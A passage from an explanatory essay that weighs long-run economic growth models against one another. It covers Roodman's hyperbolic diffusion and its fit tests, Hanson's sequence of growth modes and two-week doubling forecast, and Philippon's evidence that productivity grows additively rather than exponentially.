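In the version without shocks, growth would become explosive, passing 30 percent, in 2038, six years before the singularity, when output becomes infinite. Roodman draws a similar curve that reaches infinity in 2047. GWP on that curve would be $500 trillion in 2037, ten times its level in 2007.

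If B is 0.552 but the economy starts in 2019 from its actual growth rate of about 3 percent a year, then without shocks output becomes infinite in about 2080 instead of 2044, and explosive growth starts in about 2073. That starting rate corresponds to an s less than half as large as the estimate. Roodman's date of 2044 therefore assumes that the economy returns almost immediately to a trend growth rate more than twice its present one. Even the 2080 date assumes that growth will speed up as output rises, which has not happened since the 1960s.

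### The industrial revolution and the slowdown since

Roodman tested the fit by calculating where each figure falls in the range that the model predicts from the previous figure. For example, if output in 1870 is at the 75th percentile, it is higher than in three-quarters of the model's paths that start from the output of 1820. If the model is correct, every percentile is equally likely, and one date's percentile doesn't help predict the next.

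The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test checks the first property by comparing the spread of the percentiles with a perfectly even one. The preferred fit passes with a p-value of 0.49, meaning that a correct model would produce a spread at least this uneven about half the time. Roodman warns that the sample may be too small to reveal a problem. Both fits with annual data fail the test.

All four fits fail on the second property. If the preferred fit were correct, successive percentiles would be this strongly related less than 1 percent of the time (p = 0.007). The published estimates imply that output was at roughly the 65th percentile in 1820, the 75th in 1870 and the 98th in 1913. The percentiles drift down from about the 95th in 1960 to the low twenties in 2019.

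These percentiles overstate the model's accuracy, because its parameters already reflect all of history up to 2019. Roodman repeated the exercise using only the data available before each date. For example, he fitted the model to figures up to 1700 and simulated 10,000 paths from there to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of those paths. He then added the 1820 figure and predicted 1870, and so on up to 2019. The results for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though each new fit included more of the industrial revolution. The four figures since 1990 were all at low percentiles. For the earliest dates, the fitting procedure often failed because there were too few observations, so this stricter test effectively begins around 1500.

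Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than earlier history would suggest. The percentiles show that the industrial revolution was a bigger departure than it appears on a graph with both axes suitably stretched, where it looks like a small bump in a long, smooth rise. If the model were right, three figures in a row above the 90th percentile would happen by chance about once in a thousand tries.

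The nineteenth-century rise in growth was larger than the model predicted, which might mean that growth can speed up more abruptly than the model allows. The decline since 1960, which the model also failed to predict, is a more direct problem for the forecast date of 2047 because it covers the part of history closest to the forecast. Roodman's fit gives modern steps more weight than ancient ones, but only seven steps come after 1950, and the estimate of B depends heavily on the long-run contrast between ancient and modern growth.

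### World growth since 2019

Roodman's series ends just before the pandemic, so the years since provide a small test on data he did not use. Growth has not sped up. World output grew by an average of 3.5 percent a year in 2024 and 2025 (IMF, *World Economic Outlook Update*, 2026), and in October 2026 the IMF forecast 3.1 percent for 2026 (ABC News, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026). The World Bank projects 2.5 percent for 2026, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *World Bank warns the 2020s are becoming a 'lost decade'*, describes as the weakest pace outside a recession in nearly twenty years. The World Bank weights countries by market exchange rates, which gives less influence to fast-growing poorer countries. Roodman extended his series with IMF growth rates, so the IMF figures are the better comparison.

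With the parameters fixed at their estimates, the model's median path has output 69 percent higher in 2026 than in 2019, or growth of nearly 8 percent a year. Even if actual growth had averaged 3.5 percent a year over that period, with no recession in 2020, output in 2026 would be only 27 percent higher than in 2019. Fewer than one in five of the model's paths grow that slowly.

The model performed poorly, but not badly enough to be rejected. Its shocks are so large at today's output that 90 percent of the paths for 2026 lie between 2 percent above the 2019 level and about three times the 2019 level. Almost any result short of a depression would have fallen within that range. Extending the growth rate of the 2010s would have given a much closer forecast, with a far narrower range.

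Growth has remained low relative to the model's predictions, as it has been since 2000. If we start the model from 2026 output, still with the generous assumption and the old parameters, the median date of the explosion moves from 2047 to about 2050. Refitting the parameters to include these lower-than-predicted figures would probably delay it further. At 2026 output, the fitted equation implies trend growth of about 8 percent, and the gap between that and the actual rate is wider than in 2019.

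### What a probability of 10⁻⁶⁹ measures

In the preferred fit, random variation almost never prevents an explosion. Starting from 2019 output, the probability that a path never explodes is 8 × 10⁻⁷⁰, which is far too small to check against experience.

The fitted equation gives a probability of only 10⁻⁶⁹ that the world economy avoids an explosion, because any path that stays finite must eventually shrink towards zero. To do that, output would have to fall from $73.6 trillion to somewhere near the tipping level of $69 million, about a millionth of its present size. Repeated shocks would have to push it down against a trend that pulls upward all the way. The equation does not allow output to grow at 3 percent forever or level off at a high level, so it cannot represent the moderate growth that most economists expect.

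Even within the model, the exponent means very little. The probability of never exploding is

P = G(b·X/a)

where G is the cumulative gamma distribution with shape parameter 23.8, X is the value for 2019, and b is −B·δ. For values this small, P is roughly proportional to b raised to the power of 23.8. It therefore depends heavily on the depreciation rate δ, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If b were one standard error higher and nothing else changed, the probability would be about 10⁻⁵³, or ten million billion times as large. If δ were zero or positive, it would be exactly zero. Roodman's own standard error for the probability is almost fifty times the estimate, and his other GWP samples give results from about 10⁻⁴³ to 10⁻¹⁵³.

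The larger uncertainty is whether the equation is right at all. Suppose someone is 99 percent confident in it and thinks that, if it is wrong, the odds of an explosion are even. Their overall probability of no explosion is

0.99 × 10⁻⁶⁹ + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005

The first term is too small to affect the answer, because half a percent is more than 10⁶⁶ times the model's figure. Given these misfits, 99 percent is also far too much confidence to place in the model.

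## Growth as a sequence of separate modes

Roodman's diffusion applies one equation to all of history, and its errors come in runs. Growth was above the predicted rate in the nineteenth century and has been below it since about 1980. Such runs could arise if the growth rate changed only a few times, by a large factor each time, and stayed roughly constant in between. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), formalizes this idea by modeling two million years of world output as a handful of growth modes, long periods of roughly constant exponential growth.

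Hanson wrote the paper in September 1998 and revised it on 3 May 2000 and again that October. The figures below come from the May version. He used De Long's output series, including its adjustment for new goods, but with different population figures before 10,000 BCE. He put the population at about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million in 750,000 BCE.

### Adding exponentials together

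Hanson's simpler model is a sum, with one term for each mode:

Y = A₁ · 2^(t/D₁) + A₂ · 2^(t/D₂) + …

Here D is a mode's doubling time and A is its size at time zero. The growth rate of the total is the average of the modes' growth rates, weighted by their shares of output. A fast mode can therefore exist for a long time without visibly affecting total growth, until its share becomes large and the whole economy grows at close to its rate.

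When growth modes are added together, a new mode takes over quickly. For its share to rise from 10 to 90 percent, its size relative to the old mode must grow 81-fold, from one-ninth to nine, which takes about 6.3 doublings. If industry doubles every 15 years and farming hardly grows, that takes about 95 years. The real acceleration was more gradual. To fit it, Hanson needed an extra term with a doubling time of 58 years, for which he found no natural interpretation.

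### Slower and faster transitions

His preferred model replaces the extra term with an adjustable transition. If x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one, total output is

Y = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Economists call this a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) form. When a equals 1, it is a plain sum. When a is very large, total output nearly equals the output of the bigger mode, so the switch is sudden. The new mode's weight in the growth rate is y^a / (x^a + y^a), which changes more slowly when a is smaller, so the takeover takes 1/a times as long as in a plain sum.

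| Mode | Doubling time in the sum (years) | Starts to dominate | Doubling time in the CES model (years) | Starts to dominate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 | 2,000,000 BCE | 224,000 | 2,000,000 BCE |
| Farming | 860 | 4700 BCE | 909 | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 | 1730 | | |
| Industry | 15 | 1903 | 6.3 | 2020 |

The estimate of a is 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. Hanson reads a value above 1 as a sign that the modes replace each other, as hunters and farmers did when they competed for land. A value below 1 suggests that the modes complement each other, as farming and industry did when better farming freed workers for industry and industry improved farming.

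The world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years, which Hanson explains by saying that the transition to the industrial mode is only half complete. With a at 0.094, the mode's weight in the growth rate takes about 425 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent, from roughly 1800 to 2230. He looked for the mode's origins in activities that were already growing fast when the rest of the economy was growing slowly. The number of scientific journals, for example, has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double.

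A half-finished transition implies that growth should still be rising. The published parameters give a trend rate of about 5.0 percent a year in 2000 and 5.7 percent in 2026, eventually reaching 11 percent. World output grew 3.5 percent a year in 2024 and 2025. Part of the gap comes from the adjustment for new goods, a quadrupling since 1800, which adds about 0.7 points a year if we spread it evenly over two centuries. The rest arises because the model, like Roodman's, does not predict the recent slowdown. Christiano made this point about Hanson's version of the separate-modes view in the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*

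### A doubling time of two weeks

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that the next transition will cut the doubling time by about as much as earlier ones did. There are only two transitions between economic modes in the data, so he added a third from biology. Since animals became common some 550 million years ago, the mass of the largest animal has doubled about every 70 million years. Brain size relative to body mass raised to the power two-thirds has doubled about every 50 million. Together these give the doubling time of the largest brain:

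1 / (1/50 + (2/3)/70) ≈ 34 million years

The table applies each past factor to the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years, or 329 weeks.

| Transition | Doubling time before and after (years) | Factor | Next doubling time if the factor recurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain growth to hunting | 34 million to 224,000 | 152 | 2.2 weeks |
| Hunting to farming | 224,000 to 909 | 246 | 1.3 weeks |
| Farming to industry | 909 to 6.3 | 144 | 2.3 weeks |

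Hanson gives 2.1 weeks in the first row; the difference is due to rounding. Even at the slowest of these rates, output would grow almost seven-million-fold in a year. In his illustration, the new mode raises the growth rate by less than 0.4 percent of its previous value in 2040 and by 6 percent in 2041. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the preceding two million years.

The three results are close together, but the agreement depends on the choice of model. The sum of four exponentials fits almost as well (an average error of 1.8 percent against 1.7), yet the same method then gives next doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years, an eightyfold range. At a doubling time of four years, output would grow about 19 percent a year, which falls short of explosive growth as defined here.

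The forecast also depends on a doubling time that nobody has observed. Output last doubled in 19 years. If we use that as the doubling time of the industrial mode, the step from farming to industry shrinks to a factor of 48, and the three forecast doubling times range from 4 to 21 weeks. These still imply growth far above 30 percent a year, but they no longer agree closely.

Hanson's wording changed between versions more than his method did. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message sent to a mailing list in June 1998, Hanson expected growth with a doubling time between one month and four years to begin within about 50 years. In the May 2000 text, he finds it hard to avoid the conclusion that the world "will likely see" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time perhaps as short as two weeks. In the later text quoted in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, he writes that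 the world "could see" such a change, with a doubling time of "roughly two weeks or less". He is more cautious still in an abstract that appears to belong to the October revision, where he writes that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days rather than years.

### When the next mode would arrive

To estimate when the next mode would begin, Hanson assumed that modes bring similar amounts of growth before the next one takes over. In the CES model, hunting raised output by 8.9 doublings and farming by 7.6. He calculated how long the industrial mode would need to match each of these figures, as well as the 16 doublings of brain size. He also tried counting doublings of the mode's own term, starting when the mode becomes dominant. With a doubling time of 6.3 years from 2020, 7.6 doublings take about 48 years.

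| What is assumed to repeat | Model | Dates based on economic modes | Date based on brain growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings of world output | Sum of four | 1963, 2032, 2066 | 2162 |
| Doublings of world output | CES | 1976, 1996 | 2072 |
| Doublings of the mode's own term | CES | 2067, 2075 | 2120 |

Three of the ten dates had passed before Hanson published this version. In his preferred model, industry had already added at least 9.2 doublings by 2000, more than either earlier economic mode, so by that count a new mode is overdue. The alternative count moves the date by about eighty years using the same data. A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, objected that "within a century or so" is hardly a prediction, since most people who heard it would die before it could be checked.

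Hanson tested both models against the past by refitting them to data up to 1900 and projecting output to 2000. The sum model predicted a 35-fold rise and the CES model a 22-fold rise, while De Long's series shows a 37-fold rise. The CES model fell short mainly because it placed the industrial transition in about 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time, 6.4 years, was almost the same as with the full data. Hanson concluded that the method is better at estimating growth rates than transition dates.

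The sum's near-perfect result is impressive, but the target is uncertain. Judging by Roodman's series, output rose less than 20-fold over the century without the adjustment for new goods. The industrial mode was also well under way by 1900, so this exercise tests whether the models can follow a transition that is already partly in the data. Forecasting the next mode requires predicting a transition that has left no trace in the data.

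The closest historical parallel would be a forecaster in 1500 who knew Hanson's parameters for hunting and farming. Dividing farming's doubling time of 909 years by the factors by which growth sped up at the two earlier transitions gives an industrial doubling time of 3.7 to 6.0 years. That is close to the fitted 6.3 years, but less than half the world economy's shortest actual doubling time, 14 years in the 1960s. The farming mode would end in about 3200 if it lasted 8.9 doublings, and in about 9700 if it lasted 16. The forecaster would have correctly expected much faster growth, but would have predicted its start more than a thousand years too late.

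### How much two or three transitions can tell

If the factors are independent draws from one lognormal distribution, we can calculate a small-sample 95 percent prediction range for the next factor. With all three transitions, the range is about 40 to 760, which implies a next doubling time of three days to eight weeks. Without brain growth, only the two economic transitions remain, and the range widens to between 0.5 and 68,000. The next doubling time could then be anything from less than an hour to twelve years, so the next mode might be slower than the present one.

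So nearly all the precision in the forecast comes from the data on animal brain growth. Hanson concedes that brain growth is not obviously growth in output. It is also unclear why natural selection on brain size should follow the same distribution as changes in how people produce food or goods.

The hunting mode's doubling time is not much more certain, because it depends on an estimate, based on genetic evidence, that 10,000 people were alive two million years ago. A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* warned that genetic methods measure "effective" population size, which can fall while the actual population rises, for instance when one tribe replaces another. If the true figure was 100,000, the hunting mode's doubling time was about 370,000 years, and growth sped up by a factor of about 410 in the step to farming, instead of 246.

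The timing of the two transitions favours the view that new modes arrive sooner when the economy grows faster, though two is a tiny sample. Hunting lasted about two million years and farming about 7,000. If new modes arrived at random at a fixed rate per year, the second wait would be that short relative to the first only about once in 300 tries. Measured in doublings of output, the waits were 8.9 and 7.6, which would be unremarkable if modes arrived at a fixed rate per doubling.

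The forecast depends heavily on whether time is measured in years or in doublings of output. Two transitions in two million years imply a chance of less than one in ten thousand of another by 2100, whereas two in about 27 doublings imply roughly one in five, if output grows 3 percent a year until then. One participant in the discussion thought that the dispute between Garfinkel and Christiano was partly about this choice. If acceleration tends to come once every so many doublings, recent centuries should count for more, because they contain more doublings per year. Forty recent years without acceleration would then be stronger evidence against it than a thousand such years in the Bronze Age.

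### The case for a one-off transition

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel accepts that growth changed in character around the industrial revolution but doubts that this was one of a series of such changes. Garfinkel describes it as a phase transition, in which the world moved from slow to fast growth over a few centuries because a barrier was removed or a new feedback began. Hanson's clean exponentials are the neatest alternative to steady acceleration, but Garfinkel thinks growth in earlier eras was more likely irregular and below some rough ceiling.

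Most of the support for separate modes comes from historians' accounts of how growth happened. Robert Allen, for example, starts from the expansion of trade in early modern England, which raised wages. High wages and cheap coal then made it profitable to invent labour-saving machines. The resulting industry supported organised research, and growth began to sustain itself. Before industrialisation, nearly all energy came from plants, whether people ate them, burned them or fed them to animals. That put a soft limit on output per person, which fossil fuels removed.

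The industrial revolution was also very local. China had about thirty times as many people as Britain, yet Britain and its neighbours produced most of the key inventions. This is hard to explain if larger populations grow faster because they produce more ideas. Population also fails to explain some differences between modern countries. South Korea's economy may have grown ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of its history, and the reason was institutions, not population.

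Christiano answered that a model of world output does not have to explain which region industrialised first. China's population more than doubled between 1700 and 1800, and a delay of a few centuries is small compared with the random variation in Roodman's model. Garfinkel replied that the Chinese surge came largely from American crops on newly cleared land. According to estimates in one economic history, Chinese industry shrank by half between 1600 and 1840, and income per person fell by about a quarter. Christiano accepted that this growth was probably a blip, but still thought China would have had a good chance of rapid innovation within another 500 years. On that timescale, the local evidence is a poor guide to whether growth in the world as a whole was accelerating.

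### Paying for extra parameters

Christiano's main objection to separate modes is that they rely on extra parameters to fit the data. Each additional parameter spreads a theory's prior probability over more possible versions, so any particular version starts out less likely. The best version must then fit the data well enough to make up for its lower prior probability.

Roodman's diffusion has four parameters. Hanson's CES model has eight (a level and a doubling time for each of three modes, and two values of a), and it would need a ninth for the size of the errors. The Bayesian information criterion, a common rule for comparing models, subtracts half the natural logarithm of the number of observations from a model's log-likelihood for each parameter. With 54 observations and five extra parameters, Hanson's model would have to make the data about 20,000 times as probable as the diffusion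 does to offset the penalty, which is only about 20 percent more probability per observation.

The published fits don't show whether Hanson's model meets this standard, because he stated no error model. He compared his curves with a hyperbola, which had an average error of 10 percent and reached infinity in 2004. But that hyperbola was a fixed curve, without the accumulating random shocks of a diffusion model.

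Christiano also argued that three plain exponentials fit the figures since 1500 terribly, because growth rose through several intermediate rates. This objection holds if growth switches suddenly between modes, but it applies much less to Hanson's preferred version, which implies growth of 0.1 percent a year in 1500, 0.5 percent in 1700, 1.1 percent in 1800 and 2.5 percent in 1900. That version fits the modern period because it treats the industrial revolution as four centuries of smooth acceleration, which also makes it hard to distinguish over that period from the theory it is meant to replace. Garfinkel never expected the transition to look like a sum of exponentials. A phase change lasting several centuries would also appear as rising growth, so the figures since 1500 cannot show which theory is right.

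The two sides disagree less about farming, where Christiano agreed there is a good reason to expect a jump. Total food is the food people find plus the food they make, and growth follows a different pattern once people make more than they find. For the industrial revolution, he thought there were too many explanations. Garfinkel had listed seven differences between farming and industrial economies, including energy, transport, education and law. If seven causes change at different times, their combined effect is gradual, so a longer list makes a jump less likely unless something links the causes. Garfinkel replied that historians draw causal links between them, but admitted that their accounts are never fully satisfying.

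The economic historian Anton Howes added a reason why many separate jumps can look like a smooth curve. An improvement such as replacing the plough with the tractor brings large gains at first, but the gains run out once every farm has a tractor. Growth looks steady or accelerating when new improvements arrive often enough, and stagnant when they are far apart. The effect of each improvement on total output also depends on the size of the sector it affects. A great advance in manufacturing in 1300 would have barely raised total output, because most people farmed.

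On a graph of doubling time against output, the sequence of growth modes also follows a slope. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) reports that the industrial revolution looks almost exactly on trend on such a graph, though it calls the analysis very crude. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* puts the slope, in the terms used here, at a B of 0.5 to 0.75. Hanson's modes give a steeper slope. Output doubled 8.9 times during the hunting mode, and the growth rate then rose by 7.9 doublings. For farming, the figures are 7.6 and 7.2. The ratios, 0.89 and 0.95, correspond to a B just below 1. Across his modes, the growth rate therefore rises with the size of the economy much as it does in hyperbolic growth.

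To explain this, Hanson suggested that a faster mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, or that each unit of output may bring another chance of discovering one. Without such a rule, the model is hard to take literally because, as Roodman observes, it implies that the growth processes behind every revolution were already present two million years ago. If we run the industrial term, which doubles every 15 years, backwards, it gives a few thousand dollars' worth of goods a year in 1500 and far less than a cent's worth in 1 CE.

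### Whether repeated jumps lead to a singularity

Roodman grants that acceleration may be episodic, and gives significant weight to the possibility that the episodes are over. But he argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that episodic acceleration could still lead to a singularity. If Hanson's pattern continued, the next growth mode would be followed very quickly by an even faster one.

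The arithmetic bears this out if the pattern never changes. Suppose each mode lasts n doublings, the current doubling time is D, and each transition divides it by k. The total time taken by all future modes is

n·D · (1 + 1/k + 1/k² + …) = n·D / (1 − 1/k)

which is finite for any k above 1. With n at 8, D at 6.3 years and k at 150, the industrial mode lasts 50 years, the next 17 weeks, the one after that 20 hours and the following one 8 minutes. Output becomes infinite about four months after the first new transition.

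These results depend on k and n staying the same, or at least being drawn from the same distribution each time. If the next transition instead sped up growth by a factor of 12, and each later factor were the square root of the one before, there could still be endless new modes, each faster than the last. But all future transitions combined would speed up growth only 150-fold. The doubling time would never fall below about two weeks, and output would stay finite at every date.

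Hanson's four-term fit gives some reason to expect later transitions to speed up growth by smaller factors. Its transitions speed up growth by factors of about 150, 270, 15 and 4, in that order, and output doubles 8.7 times in the hunting mode, 7.5 times in the next and 3.2 times in the one after. Hanson prefers to treat the mode with a 58-year doubling time as a sign that the industrial transition was slow, and on that reading the decline disappears. Both readings fit the data almost equally well, so the data cannot show which is right.

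A series of transitions may also stop. If each mode has a 90 percent chance of giving way to a faster one, the chance of at least five more transitions is 59 percent, of at least twenty more is 12 percent, and of an endless series is zero. Hanson expected physical limits to end the sequence. Even a mode that doubled output only every two years would be over in forty years if it lasted for twenty doublings.

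Explosive growth requires much less than a singularity. One more transition that raised the growth rate about tenfold would be enough, and every transition in Hanson's preferred model raised it by far more. Garfinkel agreed that someone who fully accepts the episodic view and sees two past jumps should put the chance of at least one more, at any future time, above 50 percent. Cold Takes finds no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a regular pattern, but considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess if they do.

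## The record of the leading economies

Hanson's growth modes and Roodman's diffusion model both depend on world output series whose early figures are largely guesswork. Statistics for the richest economies cover only a few centuries but are much more accurate. They show little sign that growth speeds up smoothly as an economy gets larger.

According to Roodman, income per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820, with little trend. At that rate, income rises about 29-fold in two centuries. If the growth rate had risen with income according to the scale effect estimated for world output (B = 0.55), it would now be about six times its 1820 level. This is only a rough test because the equation describes total output, not income per person, but a sixfold acceleration should be easy to see in the data.

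Growth in total US output has probably slowed. Population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s. If income per person grew at its average rate in both decades, total output growth fell from about 4.6 percent a year to 2.4 percent.

Steady income growth is hard to explain with theories in which new ideas depend on a growing population. Under such theories, a fourfold fall in population growth should have slowed income growth too, an objection Roodman raises against Charles Jones's version. The objection is not decisive, because Americans also use ideas from abroad, and the number of researchers can grow faster than the population as long as the share of people in research keeps rising.

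### Constant amounts instead of constant percentages

The economist Thomas Philippon doubts that growth was ever exponential. In *Additive Growth* (2022), he points out that a quadratic curve fits US income per person since 1890 slightly better than an exponential curve. By the end of the data, the exponential curve is off by about $8,000, or 13 percent.

Philippon's main evidence concerns total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that capital and hours of work do not account for. With A for TFP, K for capital and L for hours, output is

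Y = A · K^0.3 · L^0.7

In Philippon's additive model, total factor productivity (A) rises by a constant amount each year. If US TFP is set to 1 in 1947, the yearly step is about 0.025, so growth is 2.5 percent at first, 1.25 percent after 40 years, when A has reached 2, and 1 percent after 60 years. In the growth equation dy/dt = s·y^(1+B), additive growth corresponds to B = −1, which leaves dy/dt = s.

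The table compares three economies that start at 1 and initially grow 2.5 percent a year. Growth rates in percent are in brackets.

| Years from start | Additive (B = −1) | Exponential (B = 0) | Superexponential (B = 0.55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 (2.5) | 1.00 (2.5) | 1.00 (2.5) |
| 10 | 1.25 (2.0) | 1.28 (2.5) | 1.31 (2.9) |
| 20 | 1.50 (1.7) | 1.65 (2.5) | 1.79 (3.4) |
| 40 | 2.00 (1.3) | 2.72 (2.5) | 4.27 (5.6) |
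| 60 | 2.50 (1.0) | 4.48 (2.5) | 23.8 (14.3) |
| 73 | 2.83 (0.9) | 6.20 (2.5) | infinite |

After ten years the highest path is only about 5 percent above the lowest, but after forty it is more than twice as high. A few decades of good data can therefore distinguish between the models, provided the underlying trend does not change.

When TFP grows additively, incomes rise by a larger amount each year, though their growth rate falls towards zero. The amounts increase because better technology makes it worthwhile to install more capital, so output per hour eventually grows about 1.4 times as fast as TFP in percentage terms. Philippon calculates that, with a constant population, US output in 2060 would be 1.59 times its 2020 level under the additive model and 2 times under the exponential one. These figures imply average growth of about 1.2 and 1.7 percent a year.

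### How the additive model performs

Philippon fitted both models to US data from 1947 to 1983 and used them to forecast TFP through 2019. They fit the earlier period about equally well, but after 1983 the exponential forecast runs far above actual TFP, while the additive forecast stays close to it. Economists have long tried to explain why US productivity growth slowed after the early 1970s. If growth is additive, we should expect the percentage growth rate to fall over time.

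This result is probably not due to chance. Philippon (2023), in a revised version of *Additive Growth*, simulated 5,000 histories of 73 years in which growth was exponential. In about 2 percent of them, the additive model outperformed the exponential model by as much as it does in the postwar data. It did so in 4 percent of the histories in which growth happened to slow in the second half.

Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, made a more formal comparison. (The first author is Callum Jones, not Charles Jones.) They used US TFP from 1890 to 2022, leaving out 1942 to 1946. Their two models are

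A(t) = A(t−1) + b(t) + shock

A(t) = A(t−1) · (1 + g(t)) · e^shock

The step b and the growth rate g can both drift from year to year, so either model can adapt if productivity speeds up or slows down. At each date, each model estimates its current trend from the data so far and forecasts TFP ten years ahead. Its score is the logarithm of the probability density it gave to what actually happened. If D is the additive model's lead in total score, its weight is

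w = 0.1·e^(D/4) / (0.1·e^(D/4) + 0.9)

The additive model starts with a weight of only 10 percent. Dividing D by four keeps a few unusual years from swinging the result, and a lead of D = 20 then raises the weight to 94 percent.

The weight stayed near 10 percent until about the 1970s. It then rose almost to 100 percent and has stayed there, apart from a brief dip in the 2000s. The typical ten-year forecast error was 0.26 for the additive model and 0.40 for the exponential one, on a scale where TFP in 1890 is 1. The additive model still forecast better when Jones and colleagues re-estimated the parameters every year, let the trends jump at unknown dates, or let the size of the shocks change.

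The additive model also had smaller errors in 22 of the 23 countries compared from 1950 to 2022. The paper's text names Ireland as the exception, but its table of errors points to Greece, so the paper may have swapped two entries. TFP in South Korea and Taiwan rose along nearly straight lines even during their fastest growth. The result for China is ambiguous, because TFP there stagnated until about 1980, then rose strongly, and sped up again between 2000 and 2010.

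Professional forecasters also seem to expect something close to additive growth. Jones and colleagues converted ten-year forecasts of US labour productivity into forecasts of TFP and found little of the upward curve that exponential growth implies. This is weaker evidence, because forecasters who lowered their growth forecasts after each disappointment would produce much the same pattern.

### Limits of the additive model

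The comparison involves only two models, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot reject a curve that bends upward less than an exponential. In the growth equation, the data favour a B of −1 over a B of 0, but a value in between might perform equally well. A model with a positive B would have overshot even further than the exponential model did if its forecasts started from the same growth rate.

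The yearly step has also changed a lot in some countries. Relative to US TFP in 1947, the euro area's average step fell from 0.037 before 1991 to 0.016 afterwards, and Japan's fell from 0.029 to 0.012. Denmark's stayed at 0.026, and Sweden's rose from 0.022 to 0.028. Philippon considers this a strength of the model because it distinguishes countries where the yearly step shrank from those where only the percentage growth rate fell. But a straight line drawn through the euro area's record in 1990 would have given a poor forecast.

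Even for the United States, the result depends somewhat on what counts as productivity. If we count better education as an improvement in labour rather than as part of TFP, the yearly increment in TFP appears to shrink over time, although the trend is not statistically significant. Philippon warns that future increments could be smaller if the educational gains of the twentieth century cannot happen again.

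Philippon also argues that exponential growth has implausible consequences. If the productivity boom of the 1930s, which economic historians link to electrification, had come twenty years earlier, the early lead would have compounded under exponential growth, and US output today would be twice as high. Under additive growth, it would be about 15 percent higher. The smaller figure seems more believable, but nobody can observe the alternative history, and an economy that got electricity sooner might also have got computers sooner.

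### When the steps became larger

The additive model needs very few changes of trend. A statistical test on the US series finds a single break, in 1933, though Philippon thinks it could have come at any time between the late 1920s and the Second World War. With TFP in 1890 set to 1, TFP rose by 0.017 a year before the break and by 0.057 a year after it.

Under the additive model, US TFP growth fell gradually from 1.7 percent a year in 1890 to about 1 percent in 1933, jumped to 3.3 percent, and then fell gradually to below 1 percent by 2019. The jump offset the slow declines before and after it, so the long-run average hardly changed. This may explain why two centuries of US growth look so steady.

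For earlier centuries, Philippon uses British income per person, raised to the power two-thirds, as a stand-in for TFP. This assumes that hours worked per person and capital's share of income did not change, which Philippon calls "heroic assumptions". The series switches from Britain to the United States in 1930. The table gives the steps from the 2023 version, with TFP in 1930 set to 100. The growth rates follow from the steps and the approximate level of TFP at each date.

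| Period | Yearly step | Growth at the start (percent a year) | Growth at the end (percent a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1650–1830 | 0.105 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| 1830–1930 | 0.46 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 1930–2020 | 4.18 | 4.4 | 0.9 |

The ninefold jump in 1930 is probably overstated. The series changes country and method at that point, and in the US data alone the step rose only 3.4-fold.

*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) provides better evidence on the earliest break by estimating productivity in England from 1250 to 1870. Wages alone are a misleading measure of productivity in this period, because plagues cut the population and raised wages by leaving each survivor with more land. After allowing for this, the paper finds no productivity growth before 1600. Growth began around that time, almost a century before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, so it preceded the political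 reforms that historians often credit with starting it.

The date of the second acceleration is less certain. In the working-paper version of *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) put growth at 2 percent per decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5 percent per decade from 1810 to 1860. Another version gives 3 percent per decade until 1760 and 6 percent from 1770. Both versions attribute much of the faster output growth during the industrial revolution to land's falling importance in production. As land mattered less, population growth held down output per person less.

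These English figures agree roughly with Philippon's for the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, but growth was too slow for them to show whether it was additive or exponential. Over 200 years, exponential growth of 0.2 percent a year multiplies productivity by 1.49, while adding 0.2 percent of the starting level each year multiplies it by 1.40. Philippon finds that the two models forecast about equally well in many countries between 1600 and 1914. The evidence for additive growth therefore comes almost entirely from the decades since the Second World War.

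Philippon combines the steps and the breaks in one model. In most years the step stays the same, but each year there is a small probability p of a new general-purpose technology, such as electricity, that resets it to a fraction ξ of current TFP. The expected step next year is

(1 − p)·b + p·A·ξ̄

where ξ̄ is the average of ξ. Because a new step is proportional to the level of TFP at the time, growth over many such periods would be roughly exponential if ξ kept the same average. It would be superexponential only if ξ tended to rise. In the three cases available it did rise, from 0.35 to 0.94 to 4.4 percent.

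### Falling research productivity

Research effort has grown greatly, but productivity growth has not. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity as the growth rate per unit of research. One of their cases is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Philippon reports that they found keeping up this pace took about 18 times as much research as in the 1970s, so research productivity had fallen to about one-eighteenth of its earlier level.

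The economics writer Alexey Guzey and several co-authors objected that this conclusion depends on measuring progress in percentages. If the number of transistors doubles every two years for forty years, the number added per year grows about a millionfold. Even with 18 times as much research, each unit of research then adds about 58,000 times as many transistors as before, though it produces a much smaller percentage increase.

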